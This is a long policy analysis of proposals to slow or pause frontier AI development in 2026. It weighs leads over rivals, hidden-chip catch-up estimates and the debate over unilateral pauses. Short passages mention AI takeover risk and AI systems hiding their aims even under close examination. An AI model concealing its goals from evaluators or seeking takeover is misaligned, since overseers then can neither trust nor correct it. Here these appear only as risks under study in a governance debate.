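The delays grow at later milestones, probably because researchers have to keep using the previous model, which falls further behind as AI improves faster. By contrast, Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of its announced length.

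In Gould and Bostock's results, each extra day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a delay of one year, the least that Amodei hopes for, would require a waiting period of about six months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) quotes a stricter rule floated by the AI Futures Project, under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

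All these figures are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models. Gould and Bostock's result is not independent confirmation, since an error in the shared model would affect both estimates.

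The group's forecasts have also moved by far more than the delays it is trying to measure. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this to happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a two-month delay would be hard to detect, even afterwards.

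A careful pace could also save time that companies now lose to accidents. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 because of failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If pacing prevented such setbacks, it might slow the United States little or not at all. That is reassuring to someone worried about China, but it also means that pacing would delay AI development less than its rules suggest.

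### How far ahead the United States is

A country can slow down alone only until its rivals catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. More recently, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs).

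Other figures make the lead sound much smaller. According to Futurism, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% in October. But these are differences in scores, and even a small one can take a long time to close. If the best score rose by half a percent a month, a 3% gap would represent six months of progress.

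Rivals could also emerge outside the US and China. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A developer with enough chips could therefore start from a model only slightly behind the frontier.

A 60-day waiting period would just about fit within these leads. If it delayed American companies by four months and did not affect Chinese ones, an average lead of seven months would shrink to three. A one-year halt would last longer than these leads.

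If Chinese companies depend on American models to make progress, the American lead might last longer during a slowdown than its length in months suggests. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such companies would have nothing new to copy once American companies stopped releasing better models. But a single theft of an unreleased model could eliminate the lead immediately.

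Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the more important American lead is in computing power. The US has about nine times as much as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because many experiments have to wait for earlier ones. Parrack estimates that, with equally capable models, the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could instead match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety.

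This suggests that a domestic slowdown could last longer than the lead alone allows. Suppose American companies are one year from dangerous AI at full speed and Chinese companies are seven months behind. The Americans could stop for seven months until the Chinese caught up, and then advance at the Chinese pace. At that pace, the remaining year of work would take 1.9 years, so dangerous AI would arrive about a year and a half later than it would at full speed.

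That is within the range Amodei hopes for, but the United States would have no lead when the danger was greatest. China could also speed up by pooling its chips in one project or getting around export controls. American companies would then have to choose between speeding up and falling behind.

A larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a 2028 scenario in which the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls, cracks down on distillation and ends up 12 to 24 months ahead. That lead would cover Amodei's extra year or two. But if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027, much of it might come too late.

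### Better algorithms and hidden chips

An international agreement removes the limit set by the lead, but only if it covers everyone with enough chips to matter. Large data centres are much easier for governments to find than research groups are. But as algorithms improve, any chips that governments have missed become steadily more dangerous.

Carlsmith estimates how quickly this happens. He starts from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Let h be this halving time, and let f be the hidden project's computing power as a share of what the paused leader has. The project catches up with the leader after

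T = h × log₂(1/f).

With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the project needs a little over three halvings, which take 2.2 years. The table also uses halving times of 5 and 14 months, the ends of Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, and a slower rate that might apply if governments restricted research.

| Hidden project's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months | Every 24 months |
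|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years | 13.3 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years | 19.9 years |

At the eight-month rate, each time inspectors find nine tenths of the remaining hidden chips, they add about two years. If algorithms improve half as fast, every figure in the table doubles. Once inspectors have found most of the chips, slowing research may therefore add more time than searching for the rest.

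If the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss in *AI 2040* would catch up with a paused leader in about four years. The AI Futures Project expects such a project to need more than a decade to become decisive. Becoming decisive is harder than catching up, and the plan also slows algorithmic research. If the halving time rose to 20 months, catching up would take ten years.

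Algorithms might well improve more slowly under an agreement, because fewer people would work on them, with fewer chips for experiments. But the hidden project could use AI systems to do research, which might make algorithms improve faster than in the past.

Carlsmith thinks a determined government could enforce limits on research at home fairly well, since governments already restrict some work on weapons and dangerous viruses. Checking on a rival is much harder, and the surveillance needed to be sure that nobody anywhere was working on AI would itself be frightening. He expects a large coalition could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, perhaps a good deal longer, but he seriously doubts a pause could last for decades. He also thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research. Someone who expects that research to take thirty years would find this much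 less reassuring, because the pause would probably end before the research was finished.

Whether countries would want to keep an agreement also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. You have a reason to rush if your rival is rushing. But if your rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you may prefer to go slowly even without a treaty that punishes cheating.

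But suppose several years of safety research lowered the risk from rushing to 12%. Breaking the agreement would then add only two percentage points to the risk, and a government might accept that increase to get ahead. So the agreement could become less stable as the research succeeded. It could also fail early if one government never believed in the danger.

### Forbidding progress and approving safe steps

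Carlsmith distinguishes between forbidding dangerous development, which he calls "red-lighting", and approving the next step once it is safe enough, which he calls "green-lighting". A slowdown that only forbids development is simpler to run, but it cannot let developers build the stronger systems that some plans rely on for alignment research. It also leaves governments without an agreed way to restart it.

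Within one country, approval could work much as it does for aircraft or medicines. A company that wanted to train a more capable model would give a regulator its evidence that the model would be safe, including secret details of its methods. The regulator would not build AI and would keep those details from competitors, so the companies could keep competing.

This is much harder between the United States and China. An international body would need to see the same secrets, and each country would suspect the other's inspectors of passing them on. The country in the lead would have the most to lose. Leaks could also help hidden projects catch up. At the eight-month rate, a leaked method that halves the computing power needed would bring them eight months closer. Each approval could therefore shorten the time the agreement has left.

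The countries could share all their methods, but the leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms, and national security officials would probably resist. They could forbid all progress, but they would lose the benefits of approval. Carlsmith hopes that more neutral inspectors, or AI systems that check a safety case without revealing its contents, might help, but nobody has yet shown that either would satisfy two rivals.

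The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids most of this problem at first because it consists mainly of prohibitions. *AI 2040* faces it from the start, since the two governments have to agree each time they raise the ceiling on capabilities. People who think AI must do most of the alignment research therefore need a more complicated agreement than people who would stop at today's capabilities. If they are also right that the research takes a decade, that agreement has to last a decade.

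### Overhang

An overhang could grow quickly during a long pause. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years but let other research continue. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every eight months, it would increase eightfold. If the world's stock of AI chips also doubled each year, it would grow fourfold, and the first training run after the ban could be effectively 32 times as large as the last one before it.

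This would make a sudden end to the pause dangerous, because developers could skip several generations of models that they would otherwise have tested. It would also make the pause harder to keep the longer it lasted, because a country that broke the agreement after two years would gain far more from its first training run than it would have on the first day.

Governments could reduce the problem by restricting chip production and algorithmic research as well as training, or by raising the limit in small steps after the pause instead of removing it. They could also allow training to continue during a waiting period. annawang would let companies keep training a model during the wait but use it only for safety tests. If training were blocked too, annawang warns, algorithms would keep improving while the models did not, and companies might submit fewer versions for testing.

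### Political conditions in late 2026

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which limits how fast the companies develop AI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that Trump supported building more data centres at the same time. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

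Other American leaders have openly opposed a halt. After Amodei's September essay, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted companies held accountable for what they build but also thought staying ahead of China was important. Bessent was nevertheless chosen to lead the American side in talks with China about AI that same month. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, did not expect the talks to produce a treaty, but urged both countries to use them to discuss loss of control and the speed of development. Soon afterwards, the White House announced steps towards the hotline for AI incidents.

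The calls for pacing met with suspicion in China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. The experts called for more coordination between the major economies. Their comments are not an official refusal, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments have both expressed concern about AI's risks. Chan also told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build artificial general intelligence. If Chan is right, Chinese policymakers might give up less by agreeing to a limit than American officials assume.

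The experts' suspicion points to a real difficulty in Amodei's plan for the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. The controls lengthen the American lead, which allows more time for a domestic slowdown, but they also make a joint slowdown look like a way of keeping China behind. People who think one or two years would be enough may accept this drawback, but those who think alignment needs a decade have more reason to trade some of the controls for an agreement.

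The American public seems more willing than the government to accept slower AI development. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if AI developed more slowly. But respondents were not told how much more slowly. People who support safety rules may not support years of delay once they see what they lose by it, though they could also become much more worried after another serious incident.

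Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks lobbying the federal government for a pause in the near future would be worthwhile only after an incident about ten times as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face. Until then, he would concentrate on AI companies and the state of California. A slowdown that begins after a disaster might have strong support at first and lose it as memories fade. If it succeeded, people would see the drawbacks of delay but not the catastrophe it prevented. A ten-year agreement signed in 2027 would also have to survive the American presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036.

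### What other technologies suggest

People have held back promising or powerful technologies before. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause lasted less than a year, and scientists then resumed most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Those rules are close to what Carlsmith means by approving safe steps, but few laboratories were involved, and no great power expected to win a war with the results.

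Rivals have found it harder to sustain a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and the pause held for almost three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Yet in 1963 the three countries agreed to ban all tests except those underground, and they have kept to it since. It helped that they could detect most of the banned tests from a distance.

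The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no effective inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing it. Carlsmith sees a parallel with research on AI algorithms, which would also be easy to hide. Large data centres are more like nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because outsiders can detect them. These precedents suggest that limits on large training runs are more likely to last than a ban on research.

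Money is another important difference. Few people stood to make a fortune from human cloning, and companies found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. American private investors put $258.9 billion into AI in 2025, according to the Stanford figures reported in Futurism. A plan that lets people use AI below a fixed level offers a partial substitute, so it may meet less resistance than a plan that bans more.

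Carlsmith uses the Second World War as an example of what governments can do when they are frightened enough. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. A slowdown of AI would require far fewer soldiers and weapons, but governments would have to sustain it while many of their own officials might still doubt the danger, whereas the Allies could see the armies they were fighting.

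## Is a short slowdown that holds better than a long one that may fail?

Governments that doubt they can keep up a ten-year slowdown might do better to ask for two years. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what this choice depends on. Suppose a slowdown can collapse at any time, at a constant rate of h a year. If its planned length is T years, it reaches its end with probability exp(−hT), and its expected length is

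(1 − exp(−hT))/h.

| Plan | Collapse rate h | Chance of reaching the end | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year pause | 0.3 (a 26% chance each year) | 5% | 3.2 years |
| Two-year pause | 0.05 (a 5% chance each year) | 90% | 1.9 years |

The ten-year pause almost always fails, but on average it lasts 1.3 years longer than the two-year pause. Someone who cared only about the total time would choose the ten-year pause.

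A rate of 0.3 is pessimistic, but some people expect about that. At that rate, a pause with no end date would last 3.3 years on average. An Anima Labs contributor who writes as antra thinks regulators could prevent the training of new AI for three or four years at most before somebody defected (*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*).

The ten-year pause does badly in this example because of its high collapse rate, not its length. At a rate of 0.05, it would last 7.9 years on average and have a 61% chance of lasting the full ten. Supporters of a short slowdown therefore need a reason to think that a ten-year pause is more likely than a short one to collapse in any given year. The best reason is that a long slowdown needs the cooperation of rivals, while a leading company or country can manage a short one by using up its lead.

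### When a collapse puts someone worse in front

A collapse may also do harm if a less careful developer has caught up or moved ahead in the meantime. Suppose this harm is as bad as losing L years of slowdown. The expected value of a slowdown, measured in years, is then

(1 − exp(−hT)) × (1/h − L).

| Harm from a collapse | Ten-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Equal to 1 lost year | 2.2 | 1.8 |
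| Equal to 3 lost years | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Equal to 5 lost years | −1.6 | 1.4 |

The two-year pause is better than the ten-year pause if the loss from a collapse exceeds about a year and a half. If the loss exceeds 3.3 years, the ten-year pause is worse than no pause at all.

A failed slowdown probably does the most harm when one side has stopped alone, because its rivals have kept working. The harm is smaller if everyone stopped and one country then breaks the agreement, since that country starts from roughly where the others are. The harm also depends on how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks careful and careless developers would both lose control of superintelligence, as Rob Bensinger did in 2023, has little reason to care who is ahead if the slowdown fails. That person can support a long pause that will probably fail, while someone who trusts the careful developers has much more to lose.

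### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In autumn 2026 people argued over a practical version of this question: should a careful AI company stop even if its competitors carry on? *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published on 31 October, argues that it should not. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that careful companies must stop whatever others do, that all their employees, including those who work on alignment, should quit, and that a careful country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if its rivals keep racing.

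He compares two kinds of plan. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully for decades, and Plan C is for a world that fails to get one. He groups more proposals under each letter than the AI Futures Project does. Under Plan C, the careful companies stay ahead for as long as they can, then use their joint lead to work on alignment in a surgical pause, and release a system just before a less careful company would overtake them. One company might have a six-month lead, or two companies might share a two-month lead.

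Alexander calls Plan C dangerous and would much rather have a global pause. He wants people to work hard for that pause and keep Plan C as a backup. He complains that many people now treat Plan C as a trick by accelerationists, and would ruin its chances even if doing so made a global pause only a tiny bit more likely, or no more likely at all.

Some steps in the argument are stronger than others. A global pause looks unlikely in the near future, since no government has yet agreed to limit the speed of its own companies. A company that paused alone would also soon lose its lead. Amodei's November essay, quoted by Krym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So a company that stopped for half a year would probably fall behind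 its American competitors. Alexander's preference for late research is also reasonable for people who expect to recognise when to stop.

The plan is weakest at that moment. Companies that have raced for years would have only weeks to agree with their closest competitors to stop, just as their product became most valuable. Alexander accepts that they might fail. If they did, people would have given up an early slowdown without getting the later one.

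He also assumes that stopping alone would do little to bring about a global pause. Nobody has measured this, but one can work out how large the effect would have to be. Let g be the chance of a global pause if the company carries on. Let A be the chance of success under a global pause, C the chance if careful companies spend their full lead, and R the chance if the race continues after this company has stopped. Stopping is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a global pause by more than

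(1 − g) × (C − R)/(A − R).

For example, suppose that g is 10% and A is 80%, and that careful companies with a full lead would raise the chance of success from 20% to 40%. Stopping would then have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 40%, which seems far too much to expect from one company. But for a pessimist who thinks using the lead raises the chance of success only from 10% to 12%, a 12.6% chance of a pause would be enough.

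Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that many paths to a good outcome involve something like Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that calls to stop do Plan C much harm. He thinks most of these actions help both plans, though some help one more than the other, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to improve even Plan C. For example, a researcher who quits in protest weakens the company's alignment team, which Plan C depends on, but may also make the remaining managers more worried about alignment. Which effect is larger probably depends on the person.

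### Irving's conditional pause

Irving answered Alexander three days later. He says Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause, and that Alexander admits it deep into his post. Irving defends a reversible pause, which a company would end if nobody else followed.

Keeping a slowdown short removes much of its downside. Abu Baker (2026) says in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that a one-month American slowdown would not risk the lead over China, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin one without an international agreement. A reply suggests the lead is about six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level an American model first passed on 23 April.

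The next table applies the same formula to trial pauses that use up one or two months of a six-month lead. R is now the chance of success if the company resumes with the shorter lead. The table assumes that the benefit of a lead is proportional to its length. As before, g is 10% and A is 80%.

| What the company does | Increase needed if a full lead raises success from 20% to 40% | Increase needed if it raises success from 10% to 12% |
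|---|---|---|
| Stops for good | 30 points | 2.6 points |
| Pauses for two months, then resumes if nobody follows | 13 points | 0.9 points |
| Pauses for one month, then resumes if nobody follows | 7 points | 0.4 points |

Irving's version is therefore much easier to justify than the one Alexander attacks, even for someone fairly optimistic about using the lead. But a short trial may persuade fewer people, because a competitor that knows the pause will end in a month can wait. The trial works best if the other companies want to stop and are only afraid to go first.

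There is some evidence that AI companies are willing to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter to the American government, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September the heads of the four largest companies endorsed a slower pace, even if it reduced growth, as Berkowitz reported. Two days later, however, the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) warned that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The endorsements are also limited evidence, because a company gives up very little by endorsing a slower pace until it has to delay a model.

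Anthropic's six-week training delay comes closer to a test. One commenter on Krym's post noted that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment, much as Irving recommends. But the delay is due to end in January whatever competitors do, so it puts less pressure on them than a pause that would continue if they joined. Anthropic announced it only at the end of November, too recently for anyone to judge the response.

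Irving and Alexander also disagree about whether it is easier to get a company to pause alone or to promise to pause if its competitors do. Irving thinks pausing alone is easier to get, even though a company that makes the conditional promise gives up nothing until its competitors agree. To keep that promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses alone can also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, then work with others on a stricter common definition.

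The second point is an advantage, since companies could spend months negotiating over what counts as capability research. The first partly undermines Irving's own proposal, because a company that resumes if nobody follows also has to judge whether anybody has followed. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, most of the computing power moved to other models. A competitor might have called that a pause, and an outsider could have had trouble telling whether it was one. Outside evaluators like those Anthropic has accepted would make the condition easier to check, especially if every leading company had them.

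Irving's reply refutes the claim that any company that stops alone throws away its lead. It doesn't answer most of Alexander's case against stopping permanently, which depends on how much a careful company could do with its lead. A reader could agree with both of them and support a one-month conditional pause in 2026, with Plan C as the backup.

### Whether the careful company is part of the danger

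Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) compares it with the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race. The two differ greatly in tone, but both call for the people who consider themselves the good side to build dangerous AI as fast as they can. Buterin prefers methods that would still make the world better if everybody used them. Plan C does badly by that standard, because if five companies each believe they are the careful one, all five will race and none will have much of a lead.

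Alexander replied that his first choice is a global pause and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. But he does not think the better side should give up if the bargaining fails. He compares this to war, which he thinks is evil, though he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army.

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, and promises to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. If the government then stopped the cartels itself, it would hardly reward the citizens for their plan.

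Which comparison fits better depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be even if careful developers built it. Ukraine's army isn't likely to destroy the world by accident, but a careful AI developer might. If careful developers would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 20%, it makes sense to want them in front, as Alexander does. If they would cut it only from 90% to 88%, they are mainly one more group building a dangerous technology, and Pace's comparison is closer. In both cases, their progress may also bring the danger nearer by pushing competitors to hurry.

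Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, is on the optimistic side of this divide. He thinks companies can reduce the risk with costly precautions, such as more monitoring or a delay when something looks dangerous, and that they need a lead and some market power to afford them. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he expects a pause in 2026 to look as silly later as OpenAI's 2019 refusal to release GPT-2 does today. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, and Decker says his views are independent of it.) Much of his case for waiting depends on that three-year claim, which people such as Christiano, who sees a serious risk of takeover within one year, have no reason to accept.

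### A pause that nobody can end

Some opponents of a long pause fear that it would last too long. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed date for letting it resume. He thought a temporary pause could become indefinite by accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany began a three-month suspension of some of its nuclear power, which became part of a permanent phase-out.

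Barnett's main reason is that a law requiring companies to prove safety might block them for decades, or even centuries. If the danger is that an AI system might hide its aims even under close examination, no ordinary test can show that the system is safe. An overhang would add to the delay, because people who expected a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of the pause would be reluctant to end it.

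Decker makes a similar argument. He thinks people may well solve alignment but will never know that they have, so a call for a pause is really a call for a permanent stop. But his post also contains a good answer, which is that nobody can prove two speakers mean the same thing by a word, yet people understand each other well enough to communicate. Regulators likewise approve aircraft and medicines without proof that they will never fail. A pause can end if governments set an acceptable level of risk and someone can estimate the risk well enough to tell when it has fallen that far. Barnett's argument is strong against a law that demands certainty. It is also strong if researchers never learn to detect hidden aims, but in that case it is hard to see why anyone would want to resume.

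wolajacy worries about money rather than law, and fears that markets frightened by a pause would never revive the investment boom. Never building superintelligence would, in wolajacy's view, be worse than even a moderate existential risk, and the present may be the best chance people will ever have to build it.

An investment slump would delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it for good. Barnett noted in 2023 that the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. If superintelligence needs a training run a thousand times larger than today's, and the budget for one never grows, the price would have to halve about ten times, which would take 20 to 30 years at that rate. Better algorithms would shorten the wait. Most people now alive would live to see superintelligence, though many older and sick people would not.

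Grace gives a simpler reason for considering permanent abandonment unlikely. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters say, people will not forget about it forever. She thinks those who fear a permanent pause must have oddly little faith in later generations, who could restart development. Her reply works well against wolajacy but does not fully answer Barnett, who worried about any unplanned delay of more than ten years. Both could be right if a pause dragged on for thirty years and then ended.

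Grace also thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. That depends on how one counts the losses from delay. If waiting loses 1% of what is at stake each year, a 20-year delay loses 18%. Even if the delay removed all the risk, it would be worthwhile only to someone who put the risk of going ahead above 18%. If the loss is 2.5% a year, Bostrom's figure for people alive today, that threshold rises to 39%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% is therefore right to fear a pause that drags on, but someone who puts it at 60% should see that as a much smaller danger than going ahead.

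antra fears both that a pause will collapse and that it will never end. These fears are compatible, because politics could make a ban nearly impossible to repeal while secret projects and countries outside the agreement ignored it. Careful developers would then stay bound by a pause that no longer stopped anyone else. This would be worse than an open collapse, which would at least free everyone at once. An expiry date would help, because governments would have to choose to renew the pause and could first check whether others were still keeping to it. But every renewal would give opponents another chance to end it early.

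antra adds that even if an incident led to good regulation half the time, the other half might permanently damage alignment research, and that only a strong pessimist would take that bet. Simple numbers support this. If someone sees a 20% chance of success without regulation, 60% with good regulation and 10% with bad, an even bet raises the average to 35%. If someone instead starts at 70%, and good regulation means 85% and bad means 35%, the same bet lowers the average to 60%.

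### Months of work or decades

How long alignment takes matters even more than these fears. The next table shows the chance that the ten-year and two-year pauses each last until the alignment work is finished.

| Work still needed | Ten-year pause, h = 0.3 | Two-year pause, h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86% | 98% |
| 1 year | 74% | 95% |
| 2 years | 55% | 90% |
| 5 years | 22% | 0% |
| 10 years | 5% | 0% |
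| 30 years | 0% | 0% |

Someone who expects the work to take six months should choose the two-year pause, which is almost certain to last long enough. The longer plan would only add a risk of early collapse. For someone who expects the work to take five years, the two-year pause would only delay the disaster, so even the longer plan's 22% chance of success is far better. Someone who thinks one year and five years are equally likely has about a 48% chance of success with either plan.

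Neither plan helps someone who expects alignment to take thirty years of work. A pause would need a collapse rate of about 2.3% a year to have an even chance of lasting that long, which is less than half the rate assumed for the two-year pause. People who think alignment is this hard therefore gain little from asking for a longer pause unless they can also make collapse much less likely.

One proposal tries to use hardware to make a long pause hold. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report from a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Under the proposal, governments would stop the production of chips that can train powerful models and gradually replace most or all of the existing ones. The new chips would run approved models quickly but would be of no practical use for training frontier models, even if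 stolen. The group concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible, as long as world leaders would want one if they trusted that others were pausing too or that they would catch cheating in reasonable time.

With fewer training chips in the world, a government that abandoned the pause could not simply restart its old data centres. This would give other countries time to respond, and might make cheating less tempting. But it would also take longer to end the pause if researchers solved alignment early, because new training chips would have to be built. People who expect alignment to take decades would readily accept that delay, while those who expect it to take months would have good reason to refuse.

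## Why do people who agree about alignment difficulty want opposite speeds?

People who agree that alignment is hard can still want opposite speeds because they disagree about whether rivals would stop, how soon the danger will arrive and what would be lost by delaying. Supporters of a long halt sometimes assume that anyone who comes to share their view of alignment will want a halt too. One supporter had expected even people who only partly agreed about the difficulty to join a coalition for a global halt of ten years or more, but later called this an error in *Simulating the rest of the political disagreement*.

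### Pessimists who disagree about stopping

Carlsmith's view of the danger is consistent with the one in MIRI's draft treaty. According to statements a reader collected in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He says no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence and that the benefits don't currently justify the risk. He supports the right kind of global ban until people know far more about how to build it safely.

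In the same essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thinks restraint is extremely important but would not bet everything on a very long or indefinite global pause. In his view, somebody also has to learn how to make AI safe, since most pauses are meant to allow time for that work. He also thinks the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic.

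Scher and colleagues, who wrote the treaty, mostly agree with him about the danger. They disagree with him about how long governments could maintain a halt, and they are less confident that AI will help with alignment research. Many MIRI researchers also have less reason to care whether Anthropic exists, because they expect that a careful company would lose control of superintelligence too.

Carlsmith's job at Anthropic makes the gap look wider than it is. He thinks the company may one day have to drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or public alignment research. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence would keep the ban until there was scientific agreement that development would be safe and strong public support for lifting it. When a reader asked why he had not signed, Carlsmith said he had hesitated only over the second condition, because he wanted to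 think about how much public support a safe technology should need. That is a question about values, and someone who demands more public support might want to continue a halt long after researchers had solved alignment.

Irving's and Holden Karnofsky's estimates are closer. Irving sees about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. In 2025 Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity stayed reckless. The two estimates cover slightly different outcomes, since AI could go badly without killing everyone. But both men are worried, and Karnofsky had already written in 2023 that he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him.

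Irving would have a careful company stop by itself and start again if nobody followed. Karnofsky's position depends more on the circumstances. In an interview answer quoted under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described what he would do if he ran an AI company, while stressing that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. If he had a strong case that a model was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause, however capable it was. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. In the many cases in between, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. He would consider a pause worth announcing if it led to serious regulation or persuaded other companies to stop, but not if people laughed at it and the race went on.

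Irving and Karnofsky could therefore look at the same worrying model and recommend opposite things. Irving thinks a short pause is worth trying even if the response to it is uncertain, because the company can reverse the pause. Karnofsky would first want his policy team's estimate of the response.

Mowshowitz reports similar odds from Christiano. In the grey area, Karnofsky worries that a competitor will keep working while the careful company waits, whereas Christiano worries that a thief will take the careful company's research because the company did not stop in time to secure it. The fear that a rival will get ahead can therefore be a reason to keep going if the rival mostly does its own research, or a reason to stop if it mostly copies.

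Prominent pessimists often think a halt is too unlikely to rely on, but few call it impossible, and some change their plans when the odds seem to change. In one online exchange, a participant expected the public to become alarmed about AI, but thought even this would not bring a pause once the government and the military believed in AI's power. They wanted people who understood alignment to work frantically on its hardest parts instead. Another participant had followed a similar plan but shelved it after the large readership of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, convinced them that a pause, or at least a dramatic slowdown, might be politically achievable. They changed their plan because their view of the politics had changed, not because alignment had come to look harder.

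Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that pessimists should find a halt easier to imagine than they usually do. People around the world avoid eating sand without any treaty, because almost nobody gains by eating it. If superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, rivals would have no more reason to build it than anyone else, and would mainly need to recognize this. Grace also describes a habit of treating temporary restraint as worthless.

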